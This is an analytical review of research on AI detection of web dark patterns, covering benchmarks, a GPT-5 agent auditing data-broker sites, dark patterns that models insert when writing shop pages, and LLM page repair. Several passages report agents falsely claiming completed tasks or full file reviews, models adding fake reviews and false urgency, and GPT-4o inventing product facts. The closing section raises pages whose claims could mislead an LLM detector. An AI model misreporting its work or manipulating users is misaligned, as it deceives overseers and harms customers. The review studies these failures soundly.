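Judged page by page, DPAgent missed 12 of the 185 pages with dark patterns and flagged 43 of the 233 clean ones (18%). Its recall (94%) and false-alarm rate are both higher than ResNet101's on the older collection. If 5% of pages contained dark patterns, DPAgent's precision would be about 21%, slightly below ResNet101's 26%. The test sets differ, so this doesn't show that ResNet101 is better, but most of the pages either model flagged would be false alarms if dark patterns were that rare.

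Shi and colleagues also ran DPAgent on 485 popular websites. It flagged 34% of them when it looked only at homepages and 98% when it explored further, covering about 11 pages per site. Exploration surely finds real dark patterns that a homepage doesn't show. But if DPAgent wrongly flags 18% of clean pages and its errors are independent, it would also flag nearly nine in ten clean sites of that size. The researchers checked 17 of the flagged homepages by hand and confirmed 16, which is much better than the benchmark's error rate would suggest. Either DPAgent makes fewer mistakes on homepages or the checkers were inclined to agree with it. The researchers report no such check for the sites flagged after further exploration.

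The scoring rule can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model does. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect web agents, also asked models to identify the patterns from screenshots and text. Every model found the dark pattern at least once in 63% or more of tasks. When each step counted separately, so that a model had to keep identifying the pattern for as long as it was present, accuracy ranged from 32% to 71%. The first measure suits a detector that needs to warn someone only once, while the second is closer to what continuous monitoring requires.

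*UX experts vs. AI* (Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 images for comparing human experts with AI models. Half are screenshots from AidUI's test set, and GPT-4.1 generated the other half as matched pairs with and without a dark pattern. Matching keeps a detector from telling the two images in a pair apart by their general style. But people judged the generated images and models judged the screenshots, so a difference between their scores could come from the images.

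The highest recent score is for a much smaller model. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters to check screenshots and code of web pages for 19 design faults, five of them dark patterns. The model earned a higher reward the closer its answers came to the correct labels, measured by F1. Training raised its micro F1 on 500 new pages from 0.36 to 0.84, with 94% precision and 76% recall.

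Mehta and colleagues made the test pages by having a larger model insert faults into clean designs. The same model then checked whether each fault was visible, and they discarded those that failed. This method avoids labeling pages by hand, but the visibility check also removes subtle cases, and no person checked the results. Every test page had at least one inserted fault, so the test can't measure how often the model being tested would flag a page with nothing wrong.

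| Dark pattern | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Shaming people who decline | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Hidden costs | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| No visible way to cancel | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Misdirection | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Misdirection here means visual emphasis that favours the business, as on the invented cancellation page. Misdirection was the only one of the five to stay below 0.95. DPAgent's F1 for false hierarchies was similar, at 0.64, though this was based on only 25 cases.

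Mehta and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to resolution. Their system shrinks each screenshot from 1,200 by 1,500 pixels to 448 by 544. This would shrink the cancellation page's grey button from 110 by 32 pixels to about 41 by 12, with lettering around four pixels high. The page code still contains the original sizes, but the model evidently made limited use of them. Larger images might fix much of this. Current models may also do better already, since all the scores in these benchmarks come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

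## Patterns that no single screen shows

Most of the scores so far come from detectors that judge one screen at a time. Suppose the invented subscription service replaced its lopsided cancellation page with six pages, each with accurate text and two equal buttons. A detector that examined the pages separately would pass all six, but a customer would have to turn down six requests to stay. To find this problem, a detector needs an interaction trace of the whole cancellation process.

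### What a static view misses

Obstruction often builds up over several steps. The best-documented case is Amazon's Prime cancellation process, which the FTC says the company called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Manikandan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, counts 15 options across its four pages. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (Gray, Mildner and Gairola, 2023) reconstructs the process from screenshots in the FTC's complaint. Pressing either the prominent "Remind me later" button or "Keep my benefits" took members out of the process and made them start again, which a screenshot of the button can't show.

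Gray and colleagues also compared cancelling with joining, which Amazon made very easy and offered at many points across its services. The 2025 settlement requires a way to cancel that is similar to signing up, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), so anyone checking compliance has to compare two whole processes. Amazon says it had already made the required changes. *Deception by Design* (2026) followed a 12-step order on a McDonald's self-service kiosk, where customers had to go through every offer of extras before they could pay.

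Two pages can also each be clear but contradict each other. In the data-broker audit by Sun and colleagues, some brokers said on one page that people could request their personal data by email, and on another that they accepted only a web form. Someone who reads both pages has to guess which is right, and someone who reads only one may send a request that the broker ignores.

Missing information is harder still to detect, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your data* (2025) reported that more than 30 data brokers had used code to keep their deletion instructions out of search results. The pages could be clear, but they were missing from Google's results. A follow-up, *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026), put the original number at 35 and found that eight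 still did this in May 2026. One of the eight, Fideo, said it did so deliberately, so that people would start from its homepage and find the right instructions. A program can easily find the code, but only if somebody has thought to look for it.

Finally, an interface may behave differently depending on the time or the user. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found fake countdowns only through repeated visits, and Singh and colleagues had to click before they could detect cookie refusals that did not work. Some brokers' forms show a field for the type of request only after the visitor selects California. Amazon's cancellation pages listed how many parcels, films and songs each member had received through Prime, so a detector with a new account would not get the same page as a long-standing member.

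### The audit of data brokers

The audit by Sun and colleagues is the most direct test of whether an AI agent can find such patterns. Each data broker designs its own process for Californians who ask to see their data. Sun and colleagues took 475 website addresses from California's data broker registry and kept the 456 that loaded. For a random 100 of these, a person in California went through the process with their own data, stopping just before submitting the request. Annotators then labelled the dark patterns in recordings of these sessions, with the moderate agreement described earlier.

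The audit found 14 types of dark pattern but dropped six that appeared fewer than 20 times, because their scores would have depended on a handful of cases. One of the six was the false hierarchy, so the audit doesn't measure how well the agent would do on the original cancellation page.

The agent combined GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with software that let it control a browser. It received page elements and screenshots. It was told to open the privacy links at the bottom of the homepage, read each page, list every way to submit a request, and fill in any web form as a California resident. After each choice, it waited five seconds for new fields to appear. If a form had several pages, it entered placeholder details to reach the later ones. Like the human annotator, it stopped before submitting.

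For each of the eight remaining patterns, the agent answered "present" or "absent". If it answered "present", it also recorded the page's address, the exact text, the action that revealed the pattern, and its reasons for the answer. Its instructions were not to count CAPTCHAs and other bot tests, or its own technical failures, as dark patterns.

### Four ways of instructing the agent

Sun and colleagues tried four prompts on the 100 labelled sites, each adding something to the one before.

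| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions only | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 0.61 | 78.1% |
| Plus the role of a regulator's auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% | 0.59 | 71.1% |
| Plus worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 0.77 | 95.8% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning in the examples | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 0.81 | 98.5% |

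The published scores imply that a given pattern was present at a given site about 37% of the time, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been about 63% accurate. The agent with the auditor's role was only slightly more accurate.

Giving the agent this role raised recall by 13 percentage points but cut precision by 11, so half of its alarms were false. The role description told the agent to investigate thoroughly and identify all dark patterns, which may have encouraged it to flag doubtful cases. F1 hardly changed, although the role would have looked like a clear improvement if judged by recall alone.

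Worked examples helped most. Each described a problematic design, the reasonable expectation it violated and the resulting harm. They raised precision by 30 points and left recall almost unchanged, which suggests that the agent had more trouble judging which designs were problematic than knowing what to look for. The last prompt, which added reasoning, produced the best scores, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

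The gain from the examples is probably somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues based them mainly on cases from the same 100 sites they used for the test, though they removed details that identified the brokers and added some cases from earlier research. The agent might do worse on brokers whose designs differ from those in the examples. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, with one model, and a newer model might do better.

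### Results by pattern

The agent's performance varied greatly between the eight patterns. These are the results for the last prompt.

| Pattern | Example on a broker's site | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | The form accepts one email address or device number at a time | 95.2% | 90.9% | 0.93 | 100% |
| Visual prominence | A large "create account" banner competes with a small request link | 84.0% | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |
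| Creating barriers | The broker demands a government ID without good reason | 91.3% | 85.7% | 0.88 | 97.6% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | A link for access requests leads to something else | 94.1% | 76.2% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Information without context | The instructions appear only under "Contact us" | 93.3% | 75.7% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Conflicting information | Two pages disagree on how to submit a request | 95.7% | 71.0% | 0.82 | 100% |
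| Privacy mazes | Several pages each give part of the instructions | 61.5% | 72.7% | 0.67 | 93.8% |
| Hidden information | A section on privacy rights omits a way to submit a request | 85.0% | 40.5% | 0.55 | 94.1% |

Based on counts worked out from the published scores, the agent found 198 of 266 real cases, missed 68 and raised 27 false alarms. Hidden information accounted for 25 of the misses. Privacy mazes accounted for 10 of the false alarms, perhaps because the agent had to decide how many pages are too many.

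The perfect recall for visual prominence is based on only 21 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be nearer 85%. It is also consistent with the weak scores for false hierarchies in earlier sections, because visual prominence on brokers' sites usually meant a banner or floating widget that drew attention away from the request. These are easier to spot than a difference between two buttons.

The agent did best on "adding steps", although this pattern might seem the hardest to detect without following the whole process. The typical case was a form that accepted only one identifier, which a single page can reveal. The difficulty depends on where the evidence is, not on how many steps the user takes. To detect conflicting information, the agent had to retain one page's content while reading another, and it missed nearly three cases in ten. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model compressed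 or dropped its earlier observations during long sessions, though they didn't test this.

Hidden information took several forms. Some brokers styled links to look like ordinary text, or put instructions in sections that visitors had to expand. Others mentioned a page without linking to it, or left a way of submitting requests out of a section that seemed complete. Screenshots didn't help the agent if it never opened the section containing the text.

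The low recall also distorts estimates of how common the pattern is. When Sun and colleagues ran the agent on the other 356 brokers, it flagged hidden information at 21% of the sites where it completed the process. On the labelled sites, its recall was 40.5% and its false-alarm rate was about 5.9% (three of 51 clean sites). The Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section gives:

(0.211 − 0.059) / (0.405 − 0.059) ≈ 0.44

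The true share may therefore be about 44%, twice the raw figure and close to the 45% that annotators found among the labelled sites. The agent detected "creating barriers" much better, so the correction only raises that estimate from 49% to about 50%.

### Good explanations and missed cases

Sun and colleagues scored the agent's explanations only for the 198 dark patterns it had correctly found. They counted an explanation as correct if it cited evidence in the recorded trace and identified the right kind of harm, and 195 passed. At least 93.8% of the explanations were correct for every type of dark pattern, including the types the agent often missed.

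The explanation score counts only the cases the agent found, so missed cases can't lower it. The agent found 17 of the 42 cases of hidden information and explained 16 of them correctly, which gives a score of 94%, but those 16 are only 38% of all 42 cases. The instructions also asked for a reason whenever the agent answered "absent", but the score doesn't cover those reasons.

This could easily mislead a regulator who checks only the alarms. Each sound explanation is a reason to trust the next alarm, but not to assume that the sites the agent didn't flag are free of dark patterns. To estimate what the agent misses, someone has to audit a sample of the sites it passed.

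Research on written documents suggests that AI judges have a more general weakness with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could find errors in clinical notes by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight judge designs, it happened 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

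*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap with lists of acceptable answers. The largest model in one of its tests, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 86% of wrongly added entries but only 37.5% of missing ones. It also proposed more than five unnecessary additions, on average, to lists that were already complete. Qwen2.5-72B is now old, but the clinical results are from August 2026.

Rewording the question helped the clinical judges little. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more, since this replaces a vague question ("is anything missing?") with a series of specific ones. The two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and they wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025) improved models' performance by inserting placeholders where text was missing, but an auditor doesn't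 know in advance where the gaps are.

A checklist seems well suited to data brokers because the law supplies some of the items. Sun and colleagues note that California requires brokers to offer at least two ways to submit a request, so a program could look specifically for the second one. It would still need to check where the information appears. If an email address is missing from the privacy section but present on another page, a program that searches the whole site would find it and might wrongly report that nothing is hidden. Fox and colleagues had a related problem, since both of their methods failed when a fact was deleted from its main place in the note but was still restated elsewhere.

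### Runs that the agent wrongly counted as complete

An agent also misses dark patterns when it stops too early. The browser software that Sun and colleagues used has a built-in flag for whether the agent has finished its task, but in pilot runs the flag sometimes indicated success when the agent had filled in part of a form and never pressed "next". They therefore required the agent to report any problem that kept it from finishing, choose from six categories and give evidence. They counted every run with such a report as a failure.

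| Sites | Complete according to the flag | Complete after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled sites | 95% | 87% |
| 356 other sites | 89% | 79% |

The check is better than the flag, but it still depends on the agent's own account. Sun and colleagues report that errors in these accounts were rare in their pilot studies. If the agent sometimes missed that a form had another page, the true completion rates would be lower than reported.

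Other studies give good reason to be cautious about such accounts. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested browser agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, but 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents on disrupted pages claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Both studies made the conditions deliberately difficult, so the gap between claimed and actual success is probably much smaller on ordinary brokers' sites.

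Agents also often overstate how much they have done even without any such disruption. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80% of those runs, it claimed a full review in its final report or did not disclose that it had left files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

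Smyth and colleagues could establish this because they checked the record of the agent's actions for at least one distinctive line from each file, rather than relying on the agent's report. An auditor of websites could similarly check that the agent opened every privacy link and reached the last page of each form. This check would be less complete because a website, unlike a folder with a known list of files, may contain a relevant page that has no obvious link to it.

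### How much the agent actually covers

Sun and colleagues left failed runs out of their accuracy figures. The published scores imply between 83 and 93 sites per pattern, so the number of exclusions apparently varied by pattern. Excluding failed runs is reasonable for measuring how well the agent classifies what it has seen, but an estimate of how many dark patterns an audit will find has to include the unfinished sites too.

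On the 356 unlabelled sites, the agent completed 79% of the processes. If its recall on those was the same 74.4% as on the labelled sites, and it found nothing on the rest, its effective coverage would be:

0.744 × 0.79 ≈ 0.59

The agent would then find about 59% of the dark patterns of these eight types. For hidden information alone, the figure would be 32%.

This assumes that failures have nothing to do with dark patterns, which is doubtful. A long form with several conditional pages is more likely to make the agent fail and also more likely to contain needless steps. Sun and colleagues recorded a navigation failure when the agent could not find any way to submit a request, although they acknowledge that a route so hard to find may itself be a dark pattern. Dark patterns can also steer an agent away from its task, as they do people.

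The effect of this assumption is easy to calculate. If *c* is the share of sites completed and *r* is the average number of dark patterns on an unfinished site divided by the average on a finished one, then:

coverage = recall × *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

Coverage falls to 49% if unfinished sites have twice as many dark patterns as finished ones (*r* = 2), and rises to 66% if they have half as many. The first case seems more likely, but nobody has labelled the unfinished sites separately. Coverage could also be higher than these figures if some failed runs recorded genuine dark patterns before they stopped.

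### Why runs failed, and what might help

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Automation instability | The browser crashed, the network failed or time ran out | 26.7% |
| Security barriers | A CAPTCHA or other bot protection blocked the agent | 25.8% |
| Interaction failure | The agent found the form but did not reveal all its fields | 24.4% |
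| Navigation failure | The agent could not find a way to make the request | 10.1% |
| Content format | The instructions were in a PDF or other format it could not use | 7.8% |
| Agent instability | The agent's plans or output were incomplete or inconsistent | 5.1% |

Crashes and security barriers caused more than half of the failures, and a better classifier of dark patterns would not prevent them. Sun and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash, and having it explore the alternatives in complicated forms systematically instead of following one path. They decided against disguising the agent as an ordinary visitor because this could violate websites' safeguards, and they note that sites could respond with stricter blocking. Automated auditors will therefore be unable to examine some brokers unless those brokers cooperate or a regulator compels them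 to.

Other remedies, which Sun and colleagues propose but didn't test, would change what the agent sees and remembers. The agent could expand every collapsed section before judging a page, and compare the page's code with the screenshot after each action. It could also keep a structured record of facts, such as the submission methods that each page lists, and look for contradictions only at the end. This would separate what the agent observed from its judgement of whether a requirement is excessive, and the agent could mark borderline cases as uncertain.

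For now, they recommend using the agent to decide which sites deserve attention, with people judging the borderline cases. The agent cost about $0.52 per broker, so running it on all 456 sites would cost roughly $240. They ran it only once per site. At that price, an agency could afford to repeat the failed runs, which would probably recover some of the sites lost to crashes. The agency could spend the money it saved on having people audit the sites that the agent failed to complete, along with a sample of those where it found nothing.

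## Dark patterns in interfaces written by AI models

People designed most of the pages that these detectors and agents examined. When an AI model writes a page, it often includes dark patterns that nobody asked for. Two studies have counted them, one in whole shop pages and the other in individual components such as banners and sign-up forms. The mix of dark patterns in the components was very different from the mix recorded on human-made shopping sites, which could be a problem for detectors trained on those sites.

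### Shop pages built with ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Ten made a product page and then tried to get customers to choose the shop's own shoe over other brands. The other ten made a checkout page and tried to increase newsletter sign-ups. Each participant asked for a first version and then two rounds of changes.

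Participants had to state the business goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers discarded chats in which participants mentioned design elements such as buttons, told ChatGPT to enlarge or highlight something, or used words like "force".

Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. One page started with an animated banner for the shop's own shoe, and its final version also had invented reviews, low-stock warnings, a limited-time offer and a made-up product comparison. In another chat, ChatGPT made the competing shoes smaller and less prominent.

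Krauß and colleagues call the prompts neutral, which is fair with regard to the design, but the prompts did favour the shop. One participant asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up", and a human designer might well have responded with a countdown too. The study also had no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes without a sales goal, so repeated revision could explain some of the increase.

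Some of the labels are debatable. Thirty of the 101 instances on the final pages belong to four categories that the researchers added to the ontology by Gray and colleagues and describe as arguable. The largest is "(fake) discount", with 18 instances. The shop did not exist, so nobody could say whether it would honour a discount. The invented reviews are harder to defend. In one chat, ChatGPT suggested replacing them with real customer feedback "if available".

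In the 20 chats, ChatGPT never described a design as deceptive. The closest it came to a warning was a remark that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". But it openly explained how the designs worked, telling one participant that it was using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". Anyone reading these chats could have found the manipulation without opening the page.

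Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the result, and only four raised moral concerns about things like fake reviews or needless urgency, even when asked directly. Seventeen also said that the person who wrote the prompts should be responsible for the consequences. The participants knew the shop was invented, so they may have been less careful than with a real one.

Krauß and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the prompts from five of the ChatGPT chats. Claude's final pages had 22 dark patterns and Gemini's had five, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's total is probably inflated, because the researchers made sure to include the chats in which it had produced the most dark patterns. Gemini sometimes proposed changes without making them. Claude gave the only explicit warning about ethics and legal compliance, in a chat where it had also added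 what it called "aggressive tactics".

### Components written under different instructions

In a larger and more controlled test, Chen and colleagues had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) write 15 kinds of shopping component under three sets of instructions. They repeated each combination six times, which gave 1,080 components. Of these, 603 (55.8%) had at least one dark pattern, and 330 (30.6%) had two or more.

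The baseline instructions did not refer to anyone's interests. The business version added nine goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site. The user version added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback and making functions easy to see.

| Instructions | Components with a dark pattern | Share | Dark patterns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 189 of 360 | 52.5% | 294 |
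| Business goals | 246 of 360 | 68.3% | 504 |
| User interests | 168 of 360 | 46.7% | 263 |

Business goals raised the share of components with dark patterns by 15.8 percentage points over the baseline. User interests lowered it by 5.8 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The ChatGPT study left open whether a sales goal increases dark patterns without repeated revision. The comparison with the baseline shows that it does, because every component here was a first attempt.

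The effect of business goals looks larger in the last column. The number of affected components rose by 30%, but the number of dark patterns rose by 71%, so affected components also tended to have more dark patterns each. Interface interference made up 175 of the 210 additional instances.

The kind of component affected the rate of dark patterns more than the model or the instructions did. All 72 banners for current deals contained a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking displays. The rate was 95.8% for membership sign-up and 81.9% each for account creation and membership cancellation. Rates by model ranged only from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

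The 100% figure for deal banners partly reflects the broad definition of dark patterns, because banners exist to promote offers and the annotators counted vivid colours that encourage action. Some cancellation components are harder to dismiss. Many listed the benefits the member would lose, which could be useful information, but the most extreme offered a "Pause Membership" option and no way to cancel.

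Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies warn users when they request a high-risk component. This would help, though less than the gap between the highest and lowest rates suggests. The four riskiest kinds make up 27% of all components and, going by the published rates, about 43% of those with dark patterns, so someone who reviewed only those four kinds would miss about 57% of the components with dark patterns.

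### Instructions meant to prevent dark patterns

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three more prompts on six kinds of component. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the most and fewest affected components in the first study. One prompt told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. Another gave six rules on what to avoid, based on the ontology's broad strategies. The third gave 12 rules based on human values, including autonomy, privacy, informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control".

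The table compares these with the matching components from the first study. Gemini's baseline and user-interest figures are calculated from the published totals.

| Instructions | Components with a dark pattern (of 72) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| User interests | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deception | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
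| Rules defining deception | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

The human-values prompt did best, at 15.3 points below the baseline. But the differences between the five conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in five. Comparing only the human-values prompt with the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but weak, especially since that prompt was chosen for the comparison because it did best.

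The whole drop came from Gemini, whose count halved. DeepSeek's count was 17 under both prompts. A company that adopted the human-values prompt would therefore need to test it on its own model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompt might work partly because Gemini and DeepSeek sometimes turned the values into specific choices, such as a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now", or calmer colours. The prompt also told the models to disclose what data they collect, and a missing privacy notice was one of the faults annotators looked for. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this overlap between the prompt and the test, although a page with a privacy notice is still better than one without.

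Usability rules are a poor substitute. On this smaller set, the user-interest prompt produced slightly more components with dark patterns than the baseline did. A page can be easy to use and still steer people towards what the business wants. Chen and colleagues point out that a rule such as "high visibility" can justify a garish sales banner.

### A different mix from human-made shops

Chen and colleagues translated the categories from *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the 2019 crawl, into the ontology they used for their components, then compared the components with the crawled shops.

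| Strategy | AI-written components | Human-made shops |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 63.2% | 5.6% |
| Forced action | 15.7% | 0.3% |
| Social engineering | 14.0% | 91.0% |
| Obstruction | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Sneaking | 3.5% | 1.4% |

(The AI-written shares are recalculated from the published counts, because the paper's own percentages add up to slightly less than 100.)

In the two studies, people seem to pressure customers with words, while AI models steer them through presentation. The difference is large enough that some of it may be real, but much of it probably comes from how the studies collected and labelled their data.

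The crawl found cases by sorting text, so it was bound to find many sales messages and few misleading layouts. It covered product pages, carts and checkouts, whereas most forced action in the 15 AI-written components appeared in the four for accounts or memberships. Human-made shops surely have sign-up forms that users cannot dismiss, but the crawl was not designed to find them.

The labels also differ. Colours that encourage action account for 226 of the 671 instances of interface interference in the AI-written components, and missing information accounts for another 114. Without the colour cases, interface interference's share would fall from 63% to 53%. Without either group, its share would be 46%, and it would still be the largest category.

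The label "missing information" is hard to apply to a component on its own. About two-thirds of the membership sign-up forms collected personal data with no privacy policy, but a finished site might have the policy in its footer. The models also had little reason to write customer reviews or activity messages for isolated components.

The business prompt is not a major cause of the difference. The published changes imply that interface interference made up 59% of the instances (173 of 294) under the baseline instructions.

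The whole pages that Krauß and colleagues collected from ChatGPT suggest that the format matters a lot. They counted 55 instances of social engineering and 36 of interface interference, although Chen and colleagues cite their study as also finding interface interference most common. When ChatGPT wrote a whole page with a sales goal, it used the fake discounts, reviews and limited-time offers familiar from human-made shops. It still used visual prominence often, on 17 of the 20 final pages.

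In a fair comparison, the same annotators would label current human-made and AI-written pages of the same kinds without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, it seems safe to say that AI models produce plenty of interface interference, but not that they produce 11 times as much as people do.

### What the mix means for detectors

Even an uncertain change in the mix matters, because a detector's overall recall depends on which dark patterns are common. If *s* is the share of instances that are social engineering, then:

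overall recall = *s* × recall on social engineering + (1 − *s*) × recall on everything else

Suppose a detector finds 90% of social engineering patterns and 30% of other dark patterns. These figures are invented, but many of the detectors described earlier do much better on sales messages than on unequal buttons.

| Pages | Share of social engineering | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made shops from the 2019 crawl | 91% | 85% |
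| Whole pages from ChatGPT | about 55% | 63% |
| Separate AI-written components | 14% | 38% |

Every row uses the same detector. Its developers could accurately report 85% recall on human-made shops, but someone who used it to check AI-written components would miss most of the dark patterns. The text classifiers trained on the 2019 crawl are the most exposed to this problem because they learned from messages that the components rarely contained. Reporting recall for each category would reveal the problem before anyone relied on the detector.

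Some missed dark patterns do more harm than others. In the shopping study by Guo and colleagues, people avoided every false hierarchy but usually missed hidden information. Failing to flag a red "buy" button may cost customers nothing, but failing to flag an undisclosed charge could cost them a lot. The counts of AI-written dark patterns include each as one instance, regardless of harm.

AI-written dark patterns can also look convincing to people. Guo and colleagues used language models to help write the 123 dark patterns that they planted in live websites. Participants found them highly realistic, and most did not notice that the researchers had added them. The researchers wanted dark patterns and presumably kept the good ones, so the result may not apply to dark patterns that models write by accident.

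It is still unclear whether AI-made dark patterns are harder to detect than human-made ones. The benchmark by Nwokeji and colleagues doesn't allow a fair comparison, because human experts judged only its 200 AI-made screens and AI models judged only its 200 human-made ones. Both groups would need to judge all 400. The supposedly clean AI-made screens also need careful checking, because 55.9% of the components GPT-4.1 generated in the study by Chen and colleagues contained a dark pattern.

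### Design rationales as evidence

Chen and colleagues asked the models for design rationales, written accounts of why a model designed an interface as it did. These rationales had a large effect on the results, revealing many dark patterns that were not apparent from the code alone. To identify the 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in, the annotators had to know when a form would appear and whether users could close it. They also identified a new pattern, "no way back", in which a user cannot undo a step such as adding something to the cart. They applied this label only if the model had described the component as a box on top of other content, since otherwise the browser's back button would normally work.

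These labels may record the models' stated intentions rather than the effects on users. If two models produced identical red buttons, an annotator could label one a dark pattern because the model's rationale mentioned urgency, and pass the other because the rationale mentioned the shop's logo.

A model's rationale may also not reflect what produced the design. A model trained on marketing articles can easily give a marketing reason for a colour it uses by default. Conversely, it might give an innocent reason for a harmful layout. Chen and colleagues asked for the code and the explanation in the same prompt, so the request for an explanation might have changed the design. They did not generate a matching set without that request.

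Claims about behaviour are easier to test than claims about motive, but testing them requires a working site, which these components were not. Chen and colleagues excluded JavaScript, the code that normally makes a box appear after a delay, so when a rationale described a sign-up form that would open after a delay, nobody had built that behaviour. The forced-registration count therefore includes some obstacles that were only planned. The form would be a real obstacle if a developer followed the plan, but not if the developer put it on an ordinary sign-up page.

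Several checks could show how far to trust the rationales. Annotators could label the same components with and without them, or with rationales swapped between components that look alike. If the labels changed with the rationales while the design stayed the same, the study would be measuring the rationales. Researchers could also have the models add the missing JavaScript, then test whether the forms behaved as described. They would still need an experiment with users to measure the effect on people.

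This also affects anyone who uses the Chen and colleagues dataset as ground truth. A detector that receives only a screenshot has no way to detect that a model planned to show the form to unwilling visitors, so it would be marked wrong for missing evidence that was never in its input. Giving it the model's rationale would solve that problem, but most live websites don't come with an explanation from their designer.

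Overseers should probably treat a model's rationale as a lead. If a model writes that a button is meant to create urgency, that is a good reason to look at the button, but a page still needs checking even if the model writes that it is fair. Penalising models for mentioning manipulative motives might make their explanations less candid without improving the pages.

### Asking a model to repair the page

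In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) tried to correct dark patterns without detecting them first. They gave GPT-4o the code of a page and told it to "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back with the same instruction, for ten rounds. They repeated this process five times for each of 26 designs. Four of the designs were fair, and the others covered seven types of dark pattern, all forms of interface interference or social engineering.

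The third round gave the best results. By then, GPT-4o had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%. It had broken the page in 16% of cases. Later rounds brought little improvement and more damage.

Some of the repairs added new dark patterns. One set of designs used confirmshaming, which means wording the refusal so that people feel guilty for choosing it. GPT-4o quickly made the wording fair but often greyed out one of the buttons. A detector that checked only the text would have recorded a complete success, even though the design was now manipulative in its appearance.

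Other changes introduced false information. GPT-4o invented a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, and changed a product's size from XXL to XL. It also reversed the meaning of one trick question, so that people would do the opposite of what they intended. Some fair pages got worse too. Schäfer and colleagues report that fair pages were no worse afterward in 44% of cases, though they also say that most rounds did not harm these pages.

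The researchers then wrote 12 more rules to prevent the mistakes they had seen, including one about unequal buttons. With these rules in the first prompt, the third round fully removed the manipulation in 72% of cases and partly removed it in 19%. It broke the page or changed essential facts in 3%, and only one redesign of a fair page was worse than the original. For unequal buttons, GPT-4o usually evened out the sizes first and then the colours, which is what the invented cancellation page would need.

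This improvement is encouraging but probably overstated. Schäfer and colleagues tested the new rules on the same 26 designs that had inspired them. Two researchers had discussed the ratings for the simple prompt, but only one rated the results of the improved prompt. The improved prompt also removed manipulative elements from parts of three real websites, but this demonstration gives no success rate.

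The tests used a model from 2024, and current models may well make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect editor working in the user's browser could not remove some dark patterns. For example, it could make the buttons equally prominent on each page of a long cancellation process, but if the company's server requires six pages, the customer must still go through all six.

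## Whether detectors can be fooled or gamed

Once a company or regulator relies on a detector, people have a reason to get pages past it. Gaming a detector means changing an output so that it passes while its effect on users stays the same. A company might do this deliberately by redesigning a page, and an AI developer might do it accidentally by training a page-writing model to score well on the detector. If the detector is a language model, the page's own claims could also lead it to the wrong verdict.

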